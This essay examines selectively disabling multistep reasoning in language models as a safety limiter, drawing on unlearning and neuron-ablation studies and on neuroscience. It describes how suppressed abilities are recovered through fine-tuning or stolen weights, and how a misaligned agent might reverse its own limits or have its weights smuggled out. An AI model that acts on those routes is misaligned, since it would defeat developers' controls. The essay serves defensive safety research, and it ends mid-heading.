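# Selectively Disabling Reasoning in Deployed Language Models as a Safety Measure

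## What switching off reasoning in a language model would involve

Selective disabling of reasoning is a proposed safety measure for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer would alter a model so that it could no longer plan or reason over many steps but could still read and write fluently. The hope is that such a model would be hard to use for serious harm, because the harms people fear most from AI tend to require many steps, each depending on the ones before. The measure is one kind of *capability limiter*, a change that reduces what a deployed model can do rather than what it is willing to do.

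A broadband provider might put a language model on its website to answer customers. The model should be able to explain a bill, summarise a contract, translate a reply into Polish and recall how to restart a router. These are *shallow language skills*: grammar, paraphrase, summary, translation and simple recall. But it should be unable to plan a forty-step break-in to a computer network. An intruder has to map the network, find a machine with a flaw, get a foothold on it, collect a password there and try it on the next machine, changing the plan whenever a step fails. This takes *multistep planning*, which means choosing present actions or words in view of later ones. The measure chiefly targets such planning, which is one part of a model's *reasoning capacity*, the ability to reach a correct result that needs several dependent steps.

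Current models can carry out multi-step cyber attacks on simulated networks. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. On a fixed computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two later OpenAI models broke into a better defended simulated network in every completed run, without human help or a route planted by the testers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are capable of but doesn't establish what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

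Customer service also requires some reasoning. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return a router to a shop that allows thirty days from delivery, plus fourteen for online orders. A correct answer takes three or four dependent steps. The developer wants the model to keep the ability to reason through a few steps but lose the ability to reason through forty, and the model may use the same mechanisms for both.

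### How a language model works

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*, several dozen or more in a large model. Each layer contains *attention heads* and *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) *neurons*. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "it", a head may put most of its weight on "router" earlier in the sentence and copy information about the router to the position of "it". MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron detects some pattern in the list of numbers and adds something to the list in response.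 The next layer works on the sum of everything added so far.

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they differ for each input. Its *weights* are the stored numbers, often many billions, that determine how every head and neuron behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and change the model.

Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, they run the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as ten thousand good customer-service replies. It costs far less than pretraining, and it may change the model only superficially. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety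 strategy, cites evidence that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around abilities the model already had. It also cites a finding that training a model to refuse harmful requests works mostly by changing the first few tokens of its reply.

A language model can reason in written steps or in its internal activations. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each written token goes back into the network as input, so the model can build on earlier results. Without written steps, all the dependent steps behind the next token have to fit within the depth of the network, and many do. If the customer-service model immediately answers "yes, until Friday", and is regularly right about such questions, it has done the calculation in its activations, which is called *latent reasoning*. Forbidding the model to write out its steps would therefore leave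 part of its reasoning in place. That part seems likely to grow, since according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps.

Researchers can interfere with this machinery in several ways. *Ablation* disables chosen parts of the network, for example by setting the output of certain attention heads to zero, to show what the model loses without them. *Steering* changes the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is a direction that researchers have linked to reasoning, the program replaces $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The weights do not change. *Unlearning* is further training, or direct editing of the weights, that aims to remove knowledge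 or a skill from a trained model.

### Unable or unwilling

A customer-service model on sale today would probably refuse to help the would-be intruder, because its developer trained it to. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such refusal and a limit on ability are separate goals, although developers usually pursue both in the same stage of training. Alignment, in their usage, makes a model follow human intentions and values, and what those require depends on context. The same question about network flaws may be fine from a student but dangerous from a thief. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational, and the intruder can claim to teach network defence. *Capability control*, by contrast, sets limits that hold whatever the context and however hard the user pushes. Their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more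 lethal, which they would rule out for everybody.

One objection to such limits is that a perfectly aligned model would not need them, since it would handle its own dangerous abilities well. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that the dependence on context is itself the weakness, and that a hard limit serves as a backstop in case alignment fails. That seems right, but it assumes that someone can build the hard limit, and the rest of their paper mostly catalogues how existing methods fall short.

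Their category of capability control is also broader than disabling reasoning. It includes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and rules about which tools the model may use. A filter can stop the intrusion plan from reaching the customer, but the model can still write one. Disabling reasoning would act on the model itself, so that it would not produce the plan.

### Suppression and removal

Even a change to the model itself can amount to *suppression*, which hides an ability that is still in the weights. *Removal* leaves nothing that would make the ability easier to restore than to learn from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues class most current methods as suppression. Steering can only suppress, because it never alters the weights. Training on examples of good behaviour, or on human preferences between answers, also mainly suppresses. Unlearning and careful selection of the training data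 are meant to achieve removal, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite recent evidence that unlearning, too, can leave traces from which the lost knowledge later returns.

Shah and colleagues offer a way to measure this distinction, at least in principle. Their "gold standard" is that restoring the ability should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. The ratio of the first effort to the second is near one for a fully removed ability and near zero for a thinly hidden one. Suppose teaching intrusion planning to a comparable model from scratch took 100,000 worked examples, and an intruder could restore it in the limited model with 200. The ratio would be 0.002, meaning the developer had suppressed the ability but removed very little of it.

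The standard compares the resources needed to restore an ability with those needed to create it from nothing. This comparison matters more for reasoning than for a body of facts, because a model that reads and writes fluently may already have most of what it needs to learn to reason. If so, creating the ability would take few resources, and a developer could fully meet the standard and still have a model that anyone with modest resources could teach to plan. Both the ratio and the actual amount of resources needed for restoration should therefore be measured.

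Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that researchers had not yet managed to remove an ability completely, and that doing so might damage useful abilities too much for practical use. They still see value in partial success, since anything that makes an ability harder to restore lowers the risk, particularly for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly argue that a measure that would not stop an attacker with unlimited resources may still stop most real attackers.

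### Whom the limit has to hold against

How much removal a developer needs depends on who is trying to get round the limit and what they can touch.

The broadband company's customer can only type text and read replies, on a system that someone else runs. Shah and colleagues define *misuse* as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Suppressing reasoning might be enough to prevent misuse by customers, provided they can't get around it with clever wording. It is not enough if the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, because, as Shah and colleagues note, even training data that looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards. The customer might also do the planning himself and ask the model only for the separate pieces, which is a form of the wider objection that dangerous abilities arise from combining harmless ones.

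Misuse by people who hold the weights is harder to prevent. Some developers publish their models' weights (*open-weight* release), and thieves may steal the weights of others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight models as vulnerable to tampering with weights or activations that efficiently brings out harmful behaviour. Someone with the weights can undo a limit on reasoning by deleting the code that applies steering, or by reversing fine-tuning with more fine-tuning. Only removing the ability to reason protects against this, and only to the extent that relearning it is difficult.

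The remaining danger is that the model pursues harmful plans that nobody asked for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives, and distinguishes the capabilities that would let a system escape control from its propensity to use them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will always behave as intended. Limiting planning is attractive here because it would not require anyone to know the model's goals. The limit would have to apply to latent reasoning, though, since a harmful plan need not appear in the chain of thought.

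Suppression might address this danger as long as nobody undoes it. The customer-service model has no access to its own weights, so it cannot retrain itself. An agent with wider permissions might be able to start a training run that reverses the suppression, or hand the planning to another model without it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. Suppression no longer protects anyone once an outsider has the weights, because the outsider can undo it.

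### Where the idea comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a general version of the measure, which he called *stunting*. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and he divided the ways of controlling them into limiting what they can do and trying to shape what they want. Stunting limits what an AI can do by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or restricting the data it can process. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the think tank IEET, Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a machine stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little would overcome its handicap. Bostrom was also unsure that restricting the data would work, because a very capable mind might infer a great deal from a narrow set of facts.

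Half of the dilemma applies directly to language models, since a customer-service model that has lost too much ability is no use to the broadband company. The other half applies differently. Bostrom's machine overcomes its handicap through its own intelligence, whereas a present-day model would most likely regain its planning ability because someone fine-tuned it. His examples also impair every ability at once, as slow hardware does. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on the book, raises the question of whether an AI with many separate abilities at different levels would be easier or harder to stunt by the right amount. Disabling reasoning alone relies on it being easier.

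In December 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, proposed *scoping*, which is closer to current practice. He argued that a model in a high-stakes setting should be able to do only what its application requires. A developer can scope a model passively, by making it incapable of anything outside a list of wanted tasks, or actively, by removing its ability to do a list of unwanted ones. The idea appealed partly because it could protect against unforeseen failures, since a model cannot fail dangerously at something it cannot do. Casper distinguished between removing facts, tendencies and skills, and knew of little work on skills. Reasoning is a skill, so disabling it falls in the least explored part of his plan. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues later took up scoping for models that serve a single application, and cite Casper on how easily people can reverse limits imposed by fine-tuning.

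A more recent paper on a different problem, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), presents evidence of a trade-off between excessive reasoning and safety, drawn from mathematical reasoning and a single set of harmful requests. It suggests, for future work, selectively suppressing excessive reasoning while the model runs, for instance with a marker that signals the model to skip its written thinking. This is meant to keep the model well behaved while preserving its ability to reason, whereas the proposal to disable reasoning as a safety measure uses the same method to reduce that ability.

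### Four tests

Whether any of this works for the broadband company comes down to four tests.

The target ability has to fall even when testers try hard to bring it out. A limited model's *residual capability* is what it can still do under that pressure. The result depends heavily on how much effort testers make. In AISI's 32-step and industrial-control exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. A model that fails on a small budget may therefore succeed on a larger one.

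Switching off reasoning must leave a model's language abilities intact. Enough damage to a network will destroy its ability to plan an intrusion, but it will destroy everything else too. A drop in reasoning scores is therefore evidence for the measure only if the altered model can still do tasks such as summarising a contract and translating a reply.

Reasoning has to stay disabled despite attempts at *recovery*, the return of a suppressed ability through fine-tuning, prompting or outside help. On the company's own website, the limit has to withstand prompts and any help a customer can bring to the conversation, but if the model's weights are public, it has to withstand fine-tuning by someone with money and patience.

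The model also has to be worth deploying. *Retained utility* is how much of its performance on everything else survives, including the three or four steps in the router question. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance developers now lose to safety training is lost by limiting capabilities, and little by alignment itself. If they are right, a deep cut to reasoning could greatly reduce retained utility. The company could instead buy a cheap, small model that never learned to plan a forty-step intrusion, so a large model with its reasoning disabled has to serve customers better than the small one.

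## The arguments for and against limiting reasoning instead of knowledge

The broadband company could leave its model's reasoning intact and remove dangerous knowledge instead. Without information about software flaws or stolen passwords, the model would have little basis for planning an intrusion. Most unlearning research takes this approach.

The case for limiting reasoning starts from a weakness of limiting knowledge, which is that many facts follow from other facts. A model that has forgotten a particular attack still knows how programs handle memory and how computers check passwords, because it needs that knowledge for ordinary work. If it reasons well, it may be able to work out the attack again. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts. The developer can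 then either keep deleting harmless knowledge until the model is useless or accept that the model may recover what was removed. Limiting reasoning seems to avoid this choice, because a model that cannot chain steps together cannot rebuild a missing fact, even one that nobody thought to list as dangerous.

The argument assumes that models can derive what unlearning removed, but whether they can depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce a stranger's password, or the yield of a chemical reaction that no one has run. Such facts have to come from a document or a measurement, so deleting them works even against a model that reasons very well, provided it can't look them up. Algorithms are at the other extreme, because an algorithm follows from the problem it solves and anyone with a computer can check whether it works.

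### An experiment on reinventing algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, took 20 classic algorithms, suppressed three open-weight models' knowledge of each one, and asked the models to reinvent it. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, are versions of the same small model, and the Thinking version writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The third, Gemma-4-12B, is about three times as large and also reasons in writing.

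The researchers made a separate copy of each model for each algorithm. They first fine-tuned the copy on about 3,000 examples of claiming not to know the algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding a reply only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. After this training, the three models revealed nothing about the algorithm in 90% to 96% of their answers to test questions, on average.

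Each copy then received programming problems that its missing algorithm solves, with a time limit meant to rule out slower methods. It could run code and revise its answer for up to 20 rounds, and after each failure the same model, acting as a checker, generated feedback on the error. For each algorithm, the researchers ran 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in plain language. They also read every accepted program, because a few passed the tests by using tricks. The recovery rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

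| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, general hint | After unlearning, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Models can re-derive some of what unlearning removed, but in this experiment they often failed. Without a hint, every model failed on the same nine of the 20 algorithms. Success depended heavily on difficulty, which Zhao and colleagues measured with ratings from a competitive programming site. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms and none of the six harder ones.

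Some of the successes probably came from memory. Dijkstra's algorithm was the least thoroughly forgotten in all three models, and Gemma-4-12B then "reinvented" it in 88% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what these models can invent. This limit does not apply to much larger models, which they did not put through unlearning.

A side experiment gives some idea of how larger models might differ. Without any unlearning, the researchers blocked four models from writing the names of algorithms, and recovery rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The models had evidently used the names as cues for recalling the methods. The two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, lost 18 and 21 points, while the two smaller ones lost 23 and 31. Blocking a name leaves the knowledge in place, so this doesn't measure re-derivation.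 Still, the larger models depended less on a single cue, and a developer should expect a large model to recover more after unlearning than these small ones did.

The comparison between the two Qwen models suggests that reasoning drives the recovery of unlearned knowledge, but cannot prove it. The models are the same size, and the Thinking model, which reasons at length, recovered more than four times as much without hints as the Instruct model. But it was also far better at the same problems before unlearning. The Thinking model kept 37% of its earlier success and the Instruct model kept 17%, so the gap shrinks to about twofold when each is measured against its own earlier score. The two models also had different training, and Zhao and colleagues ran the unlearning only once for each pair of model and algorithm, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

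A better comparison in the same paper uses one model throughout. When the researchers removed the checker's comments, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote less each round and often gave up, and its recovery rate fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. The model's weights, and therefore its knowledge, were the same in both conditions, but it kept reasoning productively for longer with the comments. This is fairly good evidence that sustained reasoning matters, although the comments only made recovery more frequent and didn't bring back any additional algorithm.

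The results with hints suggest that limiting reasoning alone may not be enough. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could hardly reinvent anything, but with step-by-step instructions it succeeded more often than it had before unlearning. A model that reasons badly can still carry out a plan it has memorised or been given, and an intruder might get one from a published guide or another model. Because knowledge and reasoning can each make up for a lack of the other, the case for limiting both is stronger than the case for limiting reasoning *instead of* knowledge.

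### Language and reasoning in the human brain

Even if reasoning is a good thing to limit, the developer has to be able to limit it without damaging language. The main reason to think this is possible is evidence from humans. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review evidence that some people lose language but keep their reasoning, while others have impaired reasoning but largely intact language, a pattern called a *double dissociation*.

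The evidence that reasoning can survive without language is especially clear. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet when they had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, one man solved 19 of 25 problems and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people their age. They also scored well above average at completing visual patterns. When the researchers scanned 29 healthy adults, the brain's language areas responded little or not at all to the demands of logical reasoning. Two patients is a small sample, but such severe cases are rare, and patients with milder aphasia might reason with the language they still have.

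The developer needs the opposite result, in which language survives the loss of reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have varying degrees of intellectual disability but close to typical language. They also cite people with schizophrenia, and people whose brain injuries left them with difficulty solving problems but apparently full command of language. All of these people can still reason to some extent, so they don't show how well language would survive a greater loss of reasoning.

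Lesion studies give some further support to the idea that language and reasoning can fail separately. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much of the brain damage in each of 80 patients fell within the language areas and how much within the multiple-demand network, regions active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language areas did not. The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a study of 227 patients and 165 healthy people, found impaired reasoning only after damage to the frontal lobes, with more impairment after damage on the right. This fits the same idea, since the language network is on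 the left.

Other results seem to conflict with this. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that among people with aphasia, those with worse language also do worse on complex reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke damages neighbouring brain areas together, whatever their functions, so two abilities can decline together without relying on the same areas. This seems right. The correlation has several possible explanations, but if reasoning depended on grammar, it would be very hard to explain how a man who cannot parse a simple sentence finds 39 rules out of 40.

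In the same study, finding rules in lists of numbers engaged the multiple-demand network, but judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises engaged other regions. Human reasoning therefore appears to consist of several systems. If models are similar, switching off reasoning as a unit may be difficult. A developer could disable one kind of reasoning and see scores on a logic test fall sharply, while multistep planning remained intact.

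### What an analogy from brains can show

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) applies the human distinction between language and thought to AI. It separates *formal competence*, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, which is understanding and using language in the world. Language models of the time were surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence. The paper suggests that a model might need to develop specialised mechanisms for formal competence to use language as people do.

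The human evidence does show that fluent language can exist alongside weak reasoning in at least one kind of system, which refutes the claim that the proposal is impossible in principle. The transformers that Mahowald and colleagues examined also wrote well and reasoned unreliably. But those models had never learned to reason well. They show that a developer can build a fluent model without strong reasoning, and the broadband company could get one by buying a small model. This evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can remove reasoning from a model that learned fluency and reasoning together.

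Language and reasoning may be harder to separate in a network than in the brain. A transformer learns both from one task, predicting the next token, and stores both in one set of weights. Nothing in that task directly rewards keeping them separate. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that even in people, separate mechanisms in the adult brain do not show that language and thought developed separately. Hope Kean, who led the study of the two men with aphasia, also cautions that artificial systems "may achieve similar abilities using very different internal representations and computations" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*).

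Kean and colleagues leave open whether the separation of language and reasoning in the human brain is inevitable, given what each task demands, or an accident of evolution. Large networks should tend towards the same separation if it is inevitable, but the brain gives little reason to expect it elsewhere if it is an accident. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether existing models have this separation, and notes that if they lack it, developers may need new architectures or training methods to produce it. Experiments that knock out attention heads and neurons can test for the separation directly, so they should count for more than the analogy with the brain.

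Even if reasoning could be cleanly separated from language, disabling it might still impair comprehension. Kean and colleagues stress that the human language network constantly interacts with knowledge and reasoning, because people need both to understand what others mean. A model with intact grammar but no access to reasoning might translate a contract correctly and still misjudge which clause applies to the customer.

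### The argument from shared use

The main argument against limiting reasoning is that harmless tasks depend on it as much as harmful ones. Barez and colleagues make a general version of this argument about unlearning, which they consider better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities. Removing the effect of a particular record, such as one customer's address, is relatively straightforward. General knowledge is harder because it comes from many documents, and knowledge that is safe with one user and dangerous with another is harder still. Their hardest cases include abilities that arise when basic skills combine, such as when a model uses language understanding and reasoning together to solve sophisticated problems. No particular set of training examples produced such an ability, so the developer has no specific data to remove.

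The usual training objective for unlearning shows where the difficulty lies. Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. The first term is small when the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, the second is small when it still does well on examples worth keeping, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For Dijkstra's algorithm, both sets of examples are easy to assemble. The set to forget contains 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and the set to keep contains about 20,000 other maths and coding problems. For reasoning, the developer would put the forty-step intrusion in the set to forget and the question about returning a router in the set to keep. Both require the model to use one result to reach the next. If the model uses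 the same weights to do this in both cases, the two terms push those weights in opposite directions.

Removing even a single algorithm had side effects. Gemma-4-12B's score on problems from an American school mathematics competition fell from 82% to an average of 68% across the 20 algorithms, and to 46% for one of them. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only about four points, so the damage varies a lot between models. Still, removing reasoning, which nearly every task uses, would probably do at least as much damage as removing one algorithm.

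Limiting a model's reasoning may also make it less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which no longer understands security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them, and the same worry seems to apply to reasoning. An intruder may split his plan into innocent-looking requests so that the model won't connect them. A model that can't follow a long chain of steps is less likely to notice where those requests are leading.

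The paper is a review, and it describes some possible harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. One of its main premises also supports the opposing argument. If models rebuild dangerous abilities from harmless parts, reasoning is the obvious candidate for how they do it. The paper thus gives equally good reasons to target reasoning and to expect collateral damage.

The objection about context has less force against the broadband company's plan than against unlearning in general. Removing information about network flaws fails the people who defend networks, but none of the company's customers needs a forty-step plan. The company can therefore limit the length of plans without judging anyone's purpose. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would have to judge purpose, because its customers include programmers who want help with work that takes hundreds of steps.

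### Whether fluent writing needs planning

Writing may itself require some planning, in which case limiting reasoning would harm even shallow language skills. When a model translates a reply into Polish, it has to give each adjective an ending that agrees with its noun, which often comes later, so it must in effect choose the noun first. Summarizing requires more planning, because a good first sentence depends on judging what matters in the whole document. If the model uses the same mechanism to plan for a noun and to plan the next stage of an intrusion, a limiter strong enough to stop the intrusion would also damage the translation.

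In people, these two kinds of looking ahead appear to be separate. Kean and colleagues cite evidence that the brain does demanding grammatical work, such as linking words that are far apart in a sentence, within the language network, without using the regions that handle difficult tasks in general. This makes the objection less worrying for grammar than for summaries, where choosing what to include requires knowledge and judgement. Experiments that steer a model's activations while it writes can help to show whether the two kinds are also separate in models.

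### Limiting only long tasks

A defender of the proposal can accept most of these objections and still reply that a limiter only has to make long tasks fail, not remove reasoning. Small losses of reliability accumulate over many steps, so a modest reduction in reasoning could barely affect short tasks but still cause long ones to fail.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake spoils the task. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, it succeeds at 96% of four-step tasks and 67% of forty-step tasks. If a limiter lowers $p$ to 0.95, success falls to 81% on four-step tasks and 13% on forty-step tasks. On these assumptions, the developer doesn't need to separate reasoning from language, or harmful reasoning from harmless reasoning. But a customer-service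 model would get the router question wrong nearly one time in five, which many companies would not accept. A limiter that specifically disrupted the model's ability to keep track of a long plan would do less damage to short tasks, if anyone could build it.

The calculation also assumes that a mistake is final. If the model can tell that a step has failed and try it once more, the chance of getting past each step increases from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing the forty-step task rises from 13% to 90%. Someone who can't check individual steps can start the whole task again. Ten independent attempts at 13% give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The user can also ask for four steps at a time and correct each result before continuing.

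The reply is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to notice or have serious consequences. In a long laboratory procedure, an early error may not show until weeks later, after the materials have been used up. A network intrusion gives quicker feedback, since a stolen password either works or doesn't, so it is easy to try again. But every failed login on a live network gives the defenders another chance to notice.

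## Experiments that knock out attention heads and neurons

Researchers can disable chosen attention heads or neurons in a language model, which is far more precise than the damage a stroke does to a brain. They then test the model on several kinds of task to see which abilities it has lost. The broadband company would want a set of parts whose loss ends multistep planning but leaves shallow language skills intact. The experiments so far come from research into how models work, and most use short puzzles. Their results conflict on whether reasoning depends on a few parts or on a large share of the network.

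### Finding the parts that a task uses

Before disabling anything, researchers need to know which heads and neurons affect a particular answer. The standard method is *activation patching*, which uses two prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then rerun the plural prompt, replacing the activation of a single head or neuron with the one stored from the singular prompt. If the model switches from "are" to "is", that head or neuron was carrying information about whether the subject was plural.

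Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measure the effect with *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the first prompt's right answer minus the logit of the second prompt's right answer. When the researchers insert an activation from the first run into the second, the share of the difference that it restores is

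$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and patching one head raises the second value to 1. That head restores half the difference. Nguyen and colleagues call this *sufficiency*. They test *necessity* by patching in the opposite direction and measuring how much of the right behaviour the model loses. A head can be sufficient without being necessary, because another head may do the same job when the first one fails.

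Exact patching takes a separate run for every part, and a model with 32 billion weights can have nearly 1.8 million MLP neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all their effects together. It uses the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each activation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, score neuron $i$ as

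$$(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each of the two prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between "keys" and "key" and the output depends on that activation. The formula assumes that $\mathcal{L}$ changes linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true, so researchers still have to disable the neurons to confirm the estimate.

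Researchers can disable a neuron in several ways. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a body of text. Both can cause damage beyond the loss of the neuron's information. For example, if a neuron's activation normally stays close to 2, later layers may never have received a 0 from it and may respond erratically. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by using the neuron's activation on a paired prompt, which is a value the network does produce. But that value also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. If the original subject is plural and the paired one is singular, the new value will lead the model to choose "is", whereas removing the information about number would only leave it without a basis for choosing between "is" and "are".

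### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Han and colleagues used these methods to test whether networks develop the same division of labour as the human brain. They assembled 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in reasoning about physical objects and nine in reasoning about people. For example, one formal task is to complete "132 - 129 =", and one task about people is to infer how someone feels after winning a competition. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

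For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores (1,300 to 2,500 neurons, depending on the model). They then disabled these neurons by counterfactual ablation while the model did each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. Disabling neurons selected for a formal task lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and 3.0 points on tasks in other domains. The gap was smaller for physical reasoning (16.0 points against 4.1). For social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0), it was not statistically significant on its own.

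The broadband company would care most about the effect on language. Disabling neurons selected for reasoning tasks lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only about 0.4 points. The evidence from patients is weaker on this point.

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. GPT-2 used separate neurons for language, but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning. The division among kinds of reasoning therefore appears only in models that can do the tasks, so it doesn't seem to come merely from shared vocabulary within each domain.

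It is less clear how much reasoning a developer could remove this way, because the loss depends heavily on the kind of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, counterfactual ablation of formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Mean ablation of the same neurons lowered them by 8.0 points and zero ablation by 6.2. Losses in other domains also shrank, to less than one point, so mean and zero ablation were still selective. But the developer could not use counterfactual ablation in its product, because a customer's question does not come with a paired question that has a different answer. It would have to fix the neurons at zero or at their average values, and a loss of six to eight points is too small for a safety measure.

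Disabling more neurons, the obvious remedy, causes wider damage. Han and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5-32B with counterfactual ablation. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over the four domains.

| Share of neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
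| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

A developer might do better by targeting neurons that matter for all 20 formal tasks. Each set of neurons in the table comes from a single task, and even two tasks in the same domain share few of their top neurons. The shared neurons make up an average of 12.9% of the two sets combined, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

In one demonstration, Han and colleagues pooled tasks and zeroed the 5% of neurons most important for physical reasoning. They then asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The model answered in grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. When they zeroed the language neurons instead, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. This is the pattern the proposal needs, and it appeared in free-form text, but the demonstration used only one question.

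This study is hard to apply to the proposal mainly because every task is a single prediction. The prompt contains the whole problem, and the model only has to give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. This tests short latent reasoning, whereas in a forty-step intrusion the model writes down intermediate results, acts on them and changes course when something fails. A model that can no longer work out 149 + 577 + 205 in a single prediction might still manage it by writing out the steps. The language tasks are equally small, such as choosing between "boy" and "boys" or forming the plural of an invented word, so they don't show whether the altered model could still summarise a contract.

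The study also leaves out attention heads, which should matter more when a model builds on steps it has already written.

### The attention heads behind each step of a deduction

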